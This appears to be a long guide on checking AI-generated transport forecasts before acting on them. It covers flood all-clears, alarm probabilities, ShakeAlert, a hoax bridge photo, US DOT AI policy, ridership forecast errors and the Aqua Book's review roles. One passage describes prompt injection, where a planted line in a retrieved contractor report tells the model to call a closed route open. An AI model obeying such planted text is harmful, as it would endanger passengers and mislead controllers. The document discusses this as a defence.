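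Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about overcorrection. A provider worried about automation bias might attach so many caveats to its forecasts that staff begin to reject sound ones. A test that contains only wrong forecasts would give full marks to a controller who rejects everything. The test therefore has to include sound forecasts and count how many the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes.

A transport operator could adapt methods that rail researchers have already used. In *Impact of automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson measured performance, workload and activity at three levels of signalling automation, ranging from signallers being responsible for moving all trains to software setting the routes from the timetable. For *Understanding is key*, the same researchers observed experienced signallers for 90 minutes each in four signalling centres and sorted what they did into five categories.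 An operator could use similar observation to see whether controllers look at the underpass camera before accepting a flood forecast.

A small test can reveal a serious weakness in human review. An operator that runs three shifts a day and plants one detectable error per shift will have about 40 cases in two weeks. If controllers catch 30 of 40, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 86%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to reject a safety argument that assumes controllers catch nearly every error.

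Proving that controllers are extremely reliable is much harder. To be 95% confident that they catch more than 99.9% of dangerous errors, the operator would have to plant about 3,000 errors and have the controllers catch every one. At one error per shift, this would take nearly three years, and the tool and many of the staff would change in that time. An operator whose safety argument depends on such a high catch rate would do better to install a float switch to detect water in the underpass.

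## Checking a forecast before acting on it

A float switch can detect water in an underpass, but most operational forecasts concern things no switch can detect, such as a thunderstorm due in two hours or when a repair crew will finish. Somebody still has to look at these forecasts and decide what to do. A written procedure helps because people tend to check a tool less as it proves reliable. It also lets the operator decide in advance which checks a controller may postpone when time is short.

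### Seven steps for one forecast

No single rule sets out a complete review of an AI-generated forecast. The steps in the table come from binding rules that apply to some operators, non-binding guidance, and inferences from how forecasts go wrong. The guidance includes the recommendations of Li and colleagues, who are researchers, not regulators.

| Step | What the controller finds out | Basis |
|---|---|---|
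| Source and time | What produced the forecast, and how old its inputs are | Rule for airlines' weather data; guidance elsewhere |
| Facts and inference | Which statements are data, which are calculations and which are the model's interpretation | Guidance |
| Place and units | Whether the forecast is for the right place and day, in the expected unit | Guidance for place and time; inferred for units |
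| Independent forecast | Whether a source with different inputs agrees | Inferred |
| Feasibility | Whether staff and equipment can do what the advice assumes | Guidance |
| Decision | What to do now, and who has the authority to do it | Rule for aircraft and ships; inferred elsewhere |
| Record | What the controller saw, checked and decided | Rule for some users, including US transport department staff; guidance elsewhere |

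Suppose a railway controller receives this message from a language model at 05:30: "No flooding expected at Alder Bridge today. River at 1.2 and falling. Normal speed is safe."

The message doesn't give a source for the forecast. The controller needs to know whether a flood model calculated it or the language model wrote it on its own, and when the river gauge last reported. If the last reading came at 22:40, "falling" describes the river level on the previous evening.

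Checking the source also protects against interference. Li and colleagues warn that a document or web page the model retrieves may contain instructions, which the model may treat as the operator's own. For example, someone could add a line to a contractor's report instructing the model to describe a closed route as open. Limiting what the model can do without permission reduces the harm, but the controller still needs to see which documents the model used.

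The next step is to separate the statements in the message by source. The river level is a retrieved fact, which the controller can compare with the gauge. "No flooding expected" may be a calculated output, which the controller can look up in the flood model. "Normal speed is safe" is the language model's interpretation, since neither the gauge nor the flood model contains data on train speeds. A display that put these in separate fields would save the controller from having to sort them.

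The figure 1.2 has no unit, so it could be in metres or feet, and the zero point could be the riverbed or a mark on the gauge. Two bridges may also share a name, or the gauge may be far enough downstream for the tide to affect it. For road incidents, Li and colleagues recommend checking the location and direction against mapping data and road identifiers. They also describe a system that turned road images into standard warnings for vehicles. Its messages were nearly always in the correct format, but it was poor at identifying lane status, so software that checked only the format would have passed incorrect warnings.

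Place names need the same care. After the US weather service published its map of invented towns, Mellen quoted Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, as saying that people who aren't trained to double-check place names won't realise they are making a mistake.

The controller could compare the forecast with an independent source, such as rainfall radar, a camera at the bridge or a report from the last driver to cross it. If a source conflicts with the forecast, the controller should see both. Li and colleagues recommend preserving conflicting observations and their sources, because software that merges them into one sentence hides the reason for doubt.

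Feasibility matters most when the tool recommends an action. In a test of language models planning public transport journeys around disruptions, GPT-4 scored 0.78 for connectivity and Gemini scored 0.11. The test had only nine scenarios and the models are old, but a newer model can still suggest a route that nobody can use. If the tool proposes rerouting trains, the controller has to know that the other line is open, the drivers are qualified for it and electric trains can run on it. Li and colleagues want independent software to enforce such limits, and they treat a language model's review of its own plan as a different, less direct form of evidence.

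The controller then decides and states what would change the decision, such as a new gauge reading at 06:00. The record should contain the forecast as it appeared, the age of the reading, the software version, the other evidence, the decision and the controller's name. Software can fill in nearly all of this, and the controller adds a sentence of explanation.

### Matching safeguards to failures

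Some checks don't need a person. Li and colleagues propose a safeguard or fallback for each of ten kinds of failure, and say that operators still have to validate them for each intended use. The last column applies six of these proposals to Alder Bridge.

| Failure | Safeguard or fallback in the survey | At Alder Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location or direction | Check mapping data and identifiers | Match the gauge's number to the bridge's |
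| Conflicting or missing inputs | Preserve uncertainty; abstain or seek evidence | Show "gauge not reporting" instead of an all-clear |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Monitor drift; reject unreliable cases | Withhold the all-clear in record rainfall |
| Unsupported action | Independent constraints; approved fallback | Block a diversion onto a closed line |
| Late answer or outage | Time limit, then the old policy or a person | Keep a speed restriction if no forecast arrives by 05:45 |
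| Automation bias | Sign-off, training, audit and rollback roles | Name the person who may lift a restriction |

Some safeguards depend more on the controller's attention than others. Software can compare two identifiers every time, but a controller may sign off with one click without checking the forecast. An operator should therefore automate the checks that have clear answers and keep the controller's time for questions such as whether the rainfall is unusual.

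A safeguard may also cover fewer problems than its name suggests. In iLLM-TSC, an experimental signal controller, a language model reviews decisions made by a conventional machine-learning program. If the language model's reply is unreadable, the software tries up to three times and then uses the conventional program's original choice. This procedure doesn't catch a readable reply that recommends the wrong signal. Li and colleagues note that the system would still need checks on signal timing and missed deadlines.

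### The US transport department's rule for its own staff

When it uses AI for a "final DOT action document", the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results. The policy also requires human oversight in every phase of an AI system's life, from design to disposal. Its header is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026".

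The rule on documents matters partly because the department plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, according to *Government by AI?* (Coburn, 2026). The department's top lawyer said of these regulations, "We want good enough." A final regulation would presumably count as a final action document, although the policy doesn't define the term. A traffic manager's decision to send a flight around a storm probably produces no such document, so the review rule may not apply to most operational forecasts, even inside the department.

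The policy doesn't define "qualified" or "validate" either. Since it lists validation separately from review, reading the output and finding it plausible probably doesn't count as validation. If a forecast of bridge traffic supports a final decision on a weight limit, an employee could validate the forecast by comparing earlier forecasts with traffic counts from the bridge and rerunning the calculation. Someone who knows the law but not traffic modelling might be responsible for the document without being qualified to validate the forecast.

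The policy covers the department's contractors, but not AI used or developed by regulated companies or recipients of federal funding. It therefore doesn't require an airline, a freight railway or a city bus agency with a federal grant to appoint a reviewer. The review rule arguably also doesn't apply to an AI-generated forecast in a report that a railway sends to the department, because the policy covers AI on the department's own information systems.

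The department automatically destroys generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days. AI platforms aren't approved for keeping records, so staff must move anything that qualifies as a record into a system that is. If they don't, an investigator who asks on the tenth day why someone trusted a forecast may find the decision but not the AI output it relied on. A transport operator copying the policy would do better to keep forecasts that influenced a safety decision for at least as long as its other safety records.

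### What an alarm and an all-clear mean

How much a controller should trust a forecast depends on the base rate as well as the tool's accuracy. In an invented example, flooding closes a railway line on 2% of days, and a tool gives either an alarm or an all-clear every morning. The tool catches 90% of floods and raises a false alarm on 5% of dry days.

In 1,000 days, there are 20 days with floods and 980 without. The tool raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so the chance of flooding after an alarm is 18 out of 67, or 27%. It gives an all-clear on the other 933 days. Two of those days have floods, so the chance of flooding after an all-clear is 0.2%.

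Nearly three alarms in four are false, and a controller could easily conclude that the tool is useless. Whether to act on an alarm depends on what the action costs. Suppose the controller can impose a speed restriction for the day, and it costs 1% of the loss it would avert if the line flooded. The restriction pays if

chance of flooding × loss averted > cost of the restriction.

Dividing both sides by the loss gives a threshold probability of 1%. After an alarm the probability is 27%, so the controller should restrict speed. After an all-clear it is 0.2%, so the controller should run trains normally.

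Without the tool, the chance on any given day would be the base rate of 2%, which is also above the threshold, so an operator with these costs should restrict speed every day. The tool's benefit therefore comes entirely from its all-clears, which let trains run at full speed on 933 days. Staff are more likely to question an alarm because it interrupts their work, but in this example it is the all-clear that lifts the speed restriction protecting the trains.

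### When the gauge data are stale

Suppose the river gauges stop updating and the tool catches only 40% of floods. It misses 12 of the 20 floods and gives an all-clear on 943 days. The chance of flooding after an all-clear rises to 12 out of 943, or 1.3%. That is above the threshold, so the controller should restrict speed despite the all-clear.

The table compares the cost of four policies over 1,000 days. A day of restriction costs one unit, and each flood without a restriction in place costs 100 units.

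| Policy | Days with a restriction | Floods without one | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict speed | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Restrict speed every day | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follow the tool, current data | 67 | 2 | 267 |
| Follow the tool, stale data | 57 | 12 | 1,257 |

When its data is current, the tool cuts the cost by almost three-quarters compared with restricting speed every day. Using it with stale data is worse than restricting speed every day, but the all-clear on the screen may look the same in both cases.

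The decision reverses once the tool catches fewer than about 53% of floods. An operator may not notice such a drop in the tool's overall record. If the gauge readings are stale on one day in ten, the tool still catches 85% of floods across all days, and the average chance of flooding after an all-clear is only 0.3%. That average is accurate but doesn't apply to a morning when the gauges have stopped. The controller can spot the problem in seconds by checking the time of the last reading.

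The average also assumes that gauges fail as often in dry weather as in storms. A flood can damage a gauge or cut off its power, so the data may be stale when the risk is highest. Even if the gauges work, an all-clear is less reliable in heavy rain. If the line floods on 10% of very wet days and the tool is as accurate as usual, the chance of flooding after an all-clear on such a day is 1.2%. The operator would then need a standing instruction to keep the restriction in place on very wet days, whatever the tool forecasts.

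### Second checks that use the same gauges

A controller who doubts an all-clear might consult a second tool. Suppose that tool reads the same stale gauges, misses the same 12 floods and raises the same false alarms. It will then give an all-clear on the same 943 days, so its agreement adds no information, and the chance of flooding when both give an all-clear is still 1.3%.

If the second tool instead uses rainfall radar, catches 90% of floods and errs independently of the first, it will catch about 11 of the 12 floods the first missed. The chance of flooding when both give an all-clear then falls to 0.14%. Even a camera that reveals only half the floods in time, but never raises a false alarm, would reduce the chance to 0.6%, which is below the threshold. The camera detects far fewer floods than the duplicate tool normally does, but it improves the decision because it doesn't depend on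 the gauges.

A similar problem affected ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, on 4 December 2025, when it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to the US Geological Survey's preliminary account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the software had misread data from five seismometers as an earthquake. One communications fault caused three of the false readings, a malfunctioning seismometer caused the fourth, and local noise in a town caused the fifth. The five stations that seemed to support the alert therefore represented only three separate causes. The system's safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert.

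Besides a sensor, two sources may share a power supply, mobile network, weather model or message from a repair crew. Li and colleagues cite US transport guidance that warns that a single fault can affect several backup components at once. Shared parts may be hard to see in AI products, because two suppliers can build their assistants on the same language model and buy the same weather feed. An operator can ask both suppliers for a list of inputs before buying the second tool. A control-room display could group forecasts by the measurements they use, so that three forecasts from one gauge appear as one piece of evidence.

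### Precautions that can come before review

The difference in consequences also affects whether the controller should act or investigate first. After an alarm, the controller can restrict speed immediately and investigate afterwards. If the alarm was false, the railway loses some time and can lift the restriction. But lifting a restriction by mistake can lead to an irreversible loss, so the review should come first. The airline rules on dispatchers and captains are similar, since starting a flight takes two people but changing the plan normally takes only one.

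Lifting a restriction can take more evidence than imposing it. Suppose the tool, with current data, raises an alarm. The chance of flooding is then 27%, which is enough to impose a restriction. If the independent radar tool, which is equally accurate, then gives an all-clear, the chance falls to 3.7%. This is still above 1%, so the restriction should stay. A second all-clear from another equally accurate, independent source would reduce the chance to 0.4%, and the controller could then lift the restriction.

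A more expensive precaution needs a higher chance of harm to justify it. If closing the line costs 40% of the loss it would prevent, a 27% chance after one alarm is too low to justify closure. A second, independent alarm raises the chance to 87%, which is high enough. The controller could therefore slow the trains at once, check the radar and close the line only if the radar confirms the risk.

This order of action has limits because some precautions are themselves dangerous. Stopping a full train in a hot tunnel may harm passengers, and closing a road may send lorries past a school. An operator should decide during planning which precautions cause little harm or disruption and can be reversed, since a controller can't work this out during a storm.

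The effects of false alarms also accumulate. If 49 of every 67 alarms are false, drivers and controllers may begin to ignore the restrictions, and the precaution would then no longer prevent the loss that the calculation assumes it prevents.

A precaution imposed without review, such as a speed restriction, can also last too long because nobody is responsible for ending it. A time limit would help, but it should prompt a named person to review the restriction. If the software returns trains to full speed automatically after four hours, it removes the precaution without review.

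A manager who cancels a night patrol because the forecast is dry removes a protection, and so does a workshop that skips an inspection because the tool rates a bearing as healthy. These removals are easy to miss because neither looks like overriding a safety measure. An operator could list the protections that staff usually relax after a good forecast and require the full procedure for each.

### The picture of a damaged bridge

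On the evening of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook part of north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 passenger and freight services were delayed, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was undamaged. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that Network Rail learned of the picture in the early hours and had resolved the issue by about 2 a.m.

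The picture was a hoax about existing damage rather than a tool's forecast, but Network Rail faced the same choice as a controller with an unverified alarm. It could stop trains before knowing whether the damage was real, or keep them running while it found out.

In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the transport minister Lord Hendy defended the decision. Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its established protocols are to caution trains, suspend movements and send staff to inspect while it checks driver reports, CCTV and structural monitoring systems. Hendy added that AI and public reports "do not replace evidence".

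Stopping the trains was reasonable given what Network Rail knew. An earthquake had just happened, which made damage more plausible than on an ordinary night. Even if the chance of real damage was only one in a thousand, the halt would have been worthwhile if it did less than a thousandth of the harm of the accident it might have prevented. Running trains slowly would have been a poorer precaution here than on a flooded line, because a driver at low speed can usually stop short of water but may not see a fault underneath the track.

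Software that recognises AI-generated pictures could have shown that the picture was fake, but not that the bridge was sound after an earthquake. Network Rail would then have had the same evidence as before the picture appeared, when trains were still running. An inspector at the bridge could check its condition directly, which is a better basis for restarting services than an analysis of the image.

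The decision to halt trains would be harder if such pictures appeared every week. Network Rail said the hoax caused unnecessary delay at the taxpayer's expense and added to the workload of its frontline teams. A hundred similar hoaxes a year would delay about 3,200 services. But ignoring reports would be a serious risk, because one of them might be true. It would be better to verify reports faster, for example with cameras and movement sensors at important bridges, so that each halt lasts minutes.

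The same hoax could reach a controller through a forecasting tool. If software collects social media posts and predicts which lines will close, a false picture could produce a forecast such as "Lancaster closed until noon". The forecast would look more official than the post and might not show the picture. A controller who asked for the source would find a single unverified image.

### When there is no time for review

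An earthquake warning may arrive only seconds before the shaking, which leaves no time to compare sources. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, therefore connects ShakeAlert directly to its trains. When an alert triggers the system, the trains automatically slow to 27 miles per hour, according to BART's *October 16* (2025).

The review takes place afterwards and depends on the size of the earthquake. If the magnitude is low, trains return to regular speed within five minutes. If it is high, BART has drivers hold their trains in place or move slowly to the next station. Staff inspect the track and its supporting structures, and trains resume normal operation only when the control centre gives permission. As at Lancaster, the precaution comes before the review, but here software imposes it.

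USGS doesn't describe ShakeAlert as AI, but the conditions that make BART's arrangement reasonable would apply equally to an AI-generated forecast. The automatic action is limited, train crews and controllers can reverse it within minutes, and a false alert like the one near Carson City would mostly cause delay. Because nobody can review an individual alert, BART in effect reviews the rule for responding to alerts beforehand. It had years to do this before relying on the system, which it began developing and testing in 2012. It joined ShakeAlert's pilot programme in 2017 and tests the system in an annual drill.

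An automatic response would be much harder to justify if the software's action could itself cause a serious accident. Speed would not justify letting a system open a closed line because it forecast dry weather. Such speed is also seldom needed, since a train waiting at a red signal can usually wait another ten minutes for somebody to look at the track.

### How much review a forecast needs

Few operators could apply all seven steps to every forecast. A delay model that updates every minute for thousands of trains would need far too many reviewers, and most of its errors delay passengers by a few minutes. For these forecasts, the operator can check samples and monitor the tool's overall accuracy against the fallback thresholds it set when it approved the tool.

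The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) applies a similar idea to the department's AI systems. All of them receive basic oversight and tracking. Trained officials at the lowest appropriate level manage the risks of most uses, while a committee of senior experts examines high-impact uses more closely before deployment. The plan is not entirely consistent, because in another passage the same committee approves the deployment of every AI use. The plan covers whole systems rather than individual forecasts, but a control room could divide its decisions in the same way.

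| Decision | Suitable review |
|---|---|
| Show a new arrival time | Automatic checks; samples later |
| Hold a connecting bus for four minutes | A glance at the time and source |
| Slow trains after a flood alarm | Act first, then complete the steps |
| Return to full speed after a flood | All seven steps, and a second person |
| Close a main line for the weekend | All seven steps, and a manager's approval |

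The examples are inferences, not requirements. They reflect how much harm an error could do, whether staff could undo it and how long they have. Frequency also matters, as it does under the department's AI policy. A one-minute error in a single arrival time is trivial, but the same error in every forecast for a year could make passengers miss thousands of connections.

An extra check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. After the flood alarm, the controller would keep the speed restriction even if the radar tool gave a single all-clear, so there is no reason to delay the restriction while waiting for the radar. After an all-clear from gauges whose readings may be stale, the radar forecast could change whether trains run at full speed. A controller with time for only one comparison should therefore check the gauges' all-clear against the radar forecast.

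If that comparison would take too long, the controller can check where and when the last reading was taken. Software can make both checks before the forecast appears. It could withhold any all-clear for Alder Bridge when the newest gauge reading is more than 30 minutes old, and keep the trains slow until somebody finds out why there is no newer reading.

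## Reviewing long-range planning forecasts

The passenger forecast for a new metro line is harder to check than the all-clear for Alder Bridge, which a controller can test by waiting for a new gauge reading. A planner who doubts the passenger forecast may have to wait ten years for the line to open, and by then the city has paid for the tunnels. The people who commission the forecast may also want a high number, because it makes the line more likely to be built.

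*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) describes Bangkok's US$2 billion Skytrain, where the forecast was 2.5 times the actual traffic. As a result, the city got platforms too long for its trains and a depot full of carriages it didn't need. A forecast that is too low is also expensive, because widening a busy road costs far more than building the extra lanes at the start.

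### The record before AI

Any AI-generated planning forecast has to be compared with what conventional methods achieve. In a study first published in 2005, Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. They compared the forecast that decision-makers had when approving each project with traffic in the first year of operation.

| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
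|---|---|---|
| Average difference between actual traffic and forecast | −51.4% | +9.5% |
| Share of projects more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Share of projects more than 20% above forecast | 0% | 28% |

The rail column leaves out two German projects that the researchers treated as statistical outliers. With those included, the average rail shortfall is 39.5%. The researchers also describe the rail forecasts as 106% too high on average, which is the same gap expressed as a percentage of actual passengers instead of forecast passengers. If a line is forecast to carry 100 passengers and carries 49, it carries 51% fewer than forecast, and the forecast was about twice the actual figure.

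Forecasts did not improve over the 30 years. The error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55% between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Forecasters had fitted their models to the years after the oil crises, when traffic fell, and kept the same assumptions after traffic recovered. A machine-learning model trained mainly on passenger numbers from the pandemic could be wrong for the same reason.

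Flyvbjerg and colleagues also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects. For rail, the two most common were uncertainty about where passengers would travel and deliberately slanted forecasts. For roads, they were uncertainty about the number of trips and about how land would be developed. Some came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data don't always show which. The explanations are therefore better evidence of what people in the field believed than of anyone's motives.

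The US National Academies published a larger comparison in 2020, NCHRP Report 934, which covers about 1,300 road projects. Traffic was about 6% below forecast on average. The average difference, whether above or below, was 17% of the forecast, and traffic on 90% of projects was between 38% below and 37% above forecast. For a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day, that range is 12,400 to 27,400.

Much of this uncertainty comes from events outside the model. Traffic was about 3% lower for each percentage point of unemployment in the opening year. A road that opened with 9.5% unemployment would be expected to carry 15% less traffic than one with an identical forecast that opened with 4.5%. A better traffic model can't remove that error unless it also predicts recessions.

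Forecasts from regional travel models, which simulate trips across an area, were off by 16.9% on average, compared with 22.2% for forecasts that extended past traffic counts. To improve on the regional models, an AI tool for road planning would need an average error below 16.9% on similar projects. Even then, the improvement might not change what anyone builds, because in 95% of the cases reviewed, the error was too small to alter the number of lanes needed. Fewer lanes would have been enough in 4% of cases, and more were needed in 1%.

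The National Academies found that forecasts had improved over time, but they warn against relying heavily on this finding. They used the records agencies had kept rather than a random sample, and recent records contain more routine projects such as repaving, which are easier to forecast. The two studies also found road errors in opposite directions. One likely reason is that car ownership and the number of women in paid work grew quickly between the 1970s and the 1990s, so traffic exceeded the forecasts, and that growth had largely ended by the 2000s.

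### Deception or selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues consider the errors in rail forecasts too one-sided to be honest mistakes. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) accept that deception happens but show that the pattern can arise without it.

Suppose ten proposed tram lines would each carry 10,000 passengers a day. Forecasters predict 12,000 for five of them and 8,000 for the other five, so the forecasts are right on average. A ministry with money for five lines builds the five with the highest forecasts, and each carries 17% fewer passengers than forecast. The other five would have carried 25% more than forecast, but the ministry never learns this because it doesn't build them.

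Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that when forecasts influence which projects go ahead, the chosen projects do worse on average than forecast, and that a stricter selection threshold widens the gap. An unbiased AI tool would therefore still appear optimistic if an authority judged it only by the projects it had helped to select.

Their argument also implies that a correction changes which projects the ministry chooses only when it differs between types of project, such as rail and road. If the ministry cuts every tram forecast by 17%, the ranking stays the same and it builds the same five lines, although it will have a better idea of the fares to expect.

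Uncertain forecasts are still useful for choosing projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 projects proposed for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan, added random errors to their costs and benefits, and selected the 100 with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. Even with large errors, the selected projects were much better on average than projects chosen at random.

Selection can't easily explain the whole record, because governments also choose between roads, and in the older study road traffic exceeded the forecasts. It could explain more of the difference between rail and road if forecasts have more influence on which railways get built, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe stronger competition for rail funding. A reviewer doesn't have to settle whether the forecaster was dishonest or the project just happened to get a favorable forecast, because the remedy in both cases is to look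 at how similar projects turned out.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting does this systematically. The planner identifies a group of similar past projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and places the new project within that range. The method draws on the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team in Israel that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curriculum projects, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and finished after eight years.

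Suppose consultants forecast 100,000 passengers a day for a city's first metro line, and the city uses the 25 rail projects in the table as its reference class.

1. On average, those projects carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, which suggests about 48,600 a day.
2. Only 16% of them came within 20% of their forecast, so the chance of reaching 80,000 is about one in six.
3. In 72% of them, traffic was more than 40% below forecast, so the line will probably carry fewer than 60,000.

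If the line needs 80,000 passengers to justify its cost, the city is relying on an unusually good result. The consultants may have reasons to expect one, but they have to explain how this project differs from the other 25.

Cost overruns weaken the case further, since rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). If the consultants expect a £1 billion line to bring benefits worth £1.5 billion, the benefit-cost ratio is 1.5. If costs rise by the average overrun and benefits fall in line with passenger numbers, the city pays £1.45 billion for benefits of £0.73 billion, and the ratio drops to 0.5.

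The choice of reference class strongly affects the estimate. Adding the two German outliers raises the central estimate from 48,600 to 60,500. The projects also date from the 1980s, so they may be a poor guide to a city where many people now work from home. A promoter could choose a favourable class as easily as a favourable assumption, so somebody else should choose the class, preferably before seeing the result.

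A language model could help by searching for comparable projects, provided a person confirms that each one exists and checks its figures. The model's own forecasts are harder to test, because its training text probably includes the passenger numbers of well-known railways.

### The West Coast rail competition

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that it would award FirstGroup the InterCity West Coast rail franchise, the right to run trains between London and Glasgow. Virgin, the existing operator, took legal action. While preparing its defence, the department found errors in its work, and on 3 October it cancelled the competition.

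The errors were in a safeguard against optimistic passenger forecasts, not in a forecast itself. Bidders had a reason to promise high revenue, because promising the government the highest payments could win them the contract. The department therefore required a bidder's parent company to put up a loan that the parent would lose if the franchise failed, with larger loans for riskier bids.

The department calculated the loans with a model that its staff had built for internal discussions of a different policy. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), nobody carried out extra quality checks when the department began using the model for the loans.

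The Laidlaw Inquiry, an independent review that the department commissioned, found two technical flaws. The model gave its results in real terms, without inflation, but officials treated them as the actual sums to demand. This understated the loans by nearly 50%. The model also assumed revenue would rise by 1.4% for each 1% of economic growth, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8%.

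The competition would have failed even with better arithmetic. The committee that set the loans did not follow the department's published method and treated bidders inconsistently. External lawyers raised a concern within days, but officials appear to have missed several chances to report it properly over the next seven weeks, and senior decision-makers received inaccurate accounts of how the department had set the figures. The National Audit Office concluded that managers relied too heavily on reviews with a limited scope. A parliamentary committee later put the direct cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more, according to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*.

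A language model's purpose could change in the same way, for instance if somebody took an assistant built to summarise passenger trends and used it to produce figures for a contract.

In response, the government had Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, lead a review of all its analytical models. The National Audit Office records that the 2013 final report made eight recommendations for spreading good practice. A working group set up after the review wrote the Aqua Book, a guide to checking analysis.

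### Four roles in the Aqua Book

The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, divides responsibility for a piece of analysis among four roles:

- the commissioner asks for the analysis, explains what it is for and accepts it as fit for that purpose
- the analyst designs the work, carries it out and checks it
- the assurer reviews those checks, does more where necessary and reports errors
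- the approver examines the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person may hold several roles in a quick or simple job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The amount of checking depends on the risk and on how complex the analysis is. The Government Analysis Function lists novelty and the reuse of old work among the reasons to check more, and West Coast involved both.

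Three kinds of record support these roles. A data log lists the data and who approved them. An assumptions log records who made each assumption, when and why, how reliable it is and how much it affects the result. The analyst can also give data or a whole model a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it without a review.

The 2025 edition adds advice on AI, which it says is usually a "black box", meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Because the assurer can't follow the calculation, assurance depends more on the design of the study and on experts who examine the results. Analysts should keep some data back for testing, consider automatic checks for odd behaviour and plan when to retrain the model. The approver has to confirm that someone has dealt with the risks and ethical questions. A department that hires outside analysts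 remains accountable for meeting these requirements.

The Aqua Book is guidance for government, so a private railway or a consultancy with private clients doesn't have to follow it, but either could adopt its four roles with little effort.

The Department for Transport's own appraisal guidance, TAG, covers uncertainty in more detail. In it, the department asks analysts to keep an uncertainty log, which sorts expected developments by likelihood, and to test high and low growth as well as a central case. The central case would normally include a housing estate already under construction but not one that exists only in a council's long-term vision. This distinction matters for AI-generated studies because a language model that reads both plans may describe the two estates with the same confidence.

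### Language models as stand-ins for travellers

Planners can use a language model to draft a study or search for evidence. Some researchers also want to survey models instead of people, because surveying people is slow and expensive, and a model can answer thousands of questions in the character of a commuter or a tourist.

In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) tested this on the value of travel time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. This figure affects the case for almost every transport project. If a new road saves a million hours a year, its benefits double when the assumed value rises from $8 to $16 an hour.

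The researchers told GPT-4o to imagine being a driver with a particular income, age, sex, education and reason for travelling. The model then ranked 13 options that differed in price, journey time and whether there were trucks on the road. The researchers repeated each combination 60 times and calculated the value of time that best explained the rankings. The options came from a 2001 study of real people, so the model's results could be compared directly with theirs.

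On average, the model valued an hour at $7.92, within the human range of $6.02 to $10.56 after adjustment for inflation. It also valued time more on business trips than on leisure trips, as people do. But it responded too weakly to income. When the imaginary driver's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value of time rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. The effect of income was also nearly the same for every type of trip, whereas in people it varies.

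Yan and colleagues see the results as a strong basis for simulating travellers, but think these differences need more work. For planning, the differences may matter more than the average. Suppose a toll road charges $3 to save 20 minutes, which is $9 an hour. If half the drivers value an hour at $4 and half at $12, the average is $8 and half will pay. A planner who assumes everyone's value lies between $6.74 and $8.77 will expect no one to use the road. The planner would also misjudge who benefits, since the toll road mainly helps drivers with high incomes.

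The human study is also old enough to have been in GPT-4o's training data, so part of the agreement could come from memorization. The experiment covers only one country and one model, which newer models have surpassed. A planner using a current model would need to repeat the comparison with a recent local survey and check each income group separately.

Evidence on other planning tasks is limited. Yan and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which language models chose between types of transport. In both, the models chose each type at different rates than people did, although one team found ways to bring the rates much closer. The survey by Li and colleagues doesn't add the missing evidence, because it treats general models of travel behaviour as background unless researchers tested them on an operational task. None of this work compares a language model's ridership forecast with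 the number of people who later used the line.

### An invented source, an old figure and a hopeful assumption

In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report on welfare compliance that cited invented academic work, and disclosed that it had used a language model. Transport authorities buy studies from the same kinds of firm.

Suppose a council commissions a demand study for a tram line due to open in 2036, and the consultants draft it with a language model. The draft contains three errors. It cites a nonexistent study for the claim that 30% of tram passengers used to drive. It gives the town's population as 84,000, the correct figure for 2011, but 96,000 people live there now. It also assumes that developers will finish 6,000 homes beside the line before it opens.

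| Error | Role best placed to catch it | Useful record | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Analyst, then assurer | Data log with a copy of each source | The assurer checks only a sample |
| Old population figure | Analyst, then assurer | Date and sunset date in the data log | The model supplied the figure without a date |
| Hopeful housing assumption | Assurer and approver | Assumptions log | The commissioner supplied it and wants the line |

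The analyst should discover an invented source when trying to save a copy of it. If the analyst misses it, the assurer has to find it, and checking a small sample may not be enough. If a report has 200 references, four of them invented, and the assurer opens 20 at random, there is a 65% chance of missing all four. It would be better to open every source that supplies a number used in the forecast and sample the rest. Software can check whether a publication exists, but a person still has to check that it supports the claim, because a wrong figure attributed to a real study does as much damage as an invented source. The approver is unlikely to notice either problem, having mostly seen evidence that other people have already checked.

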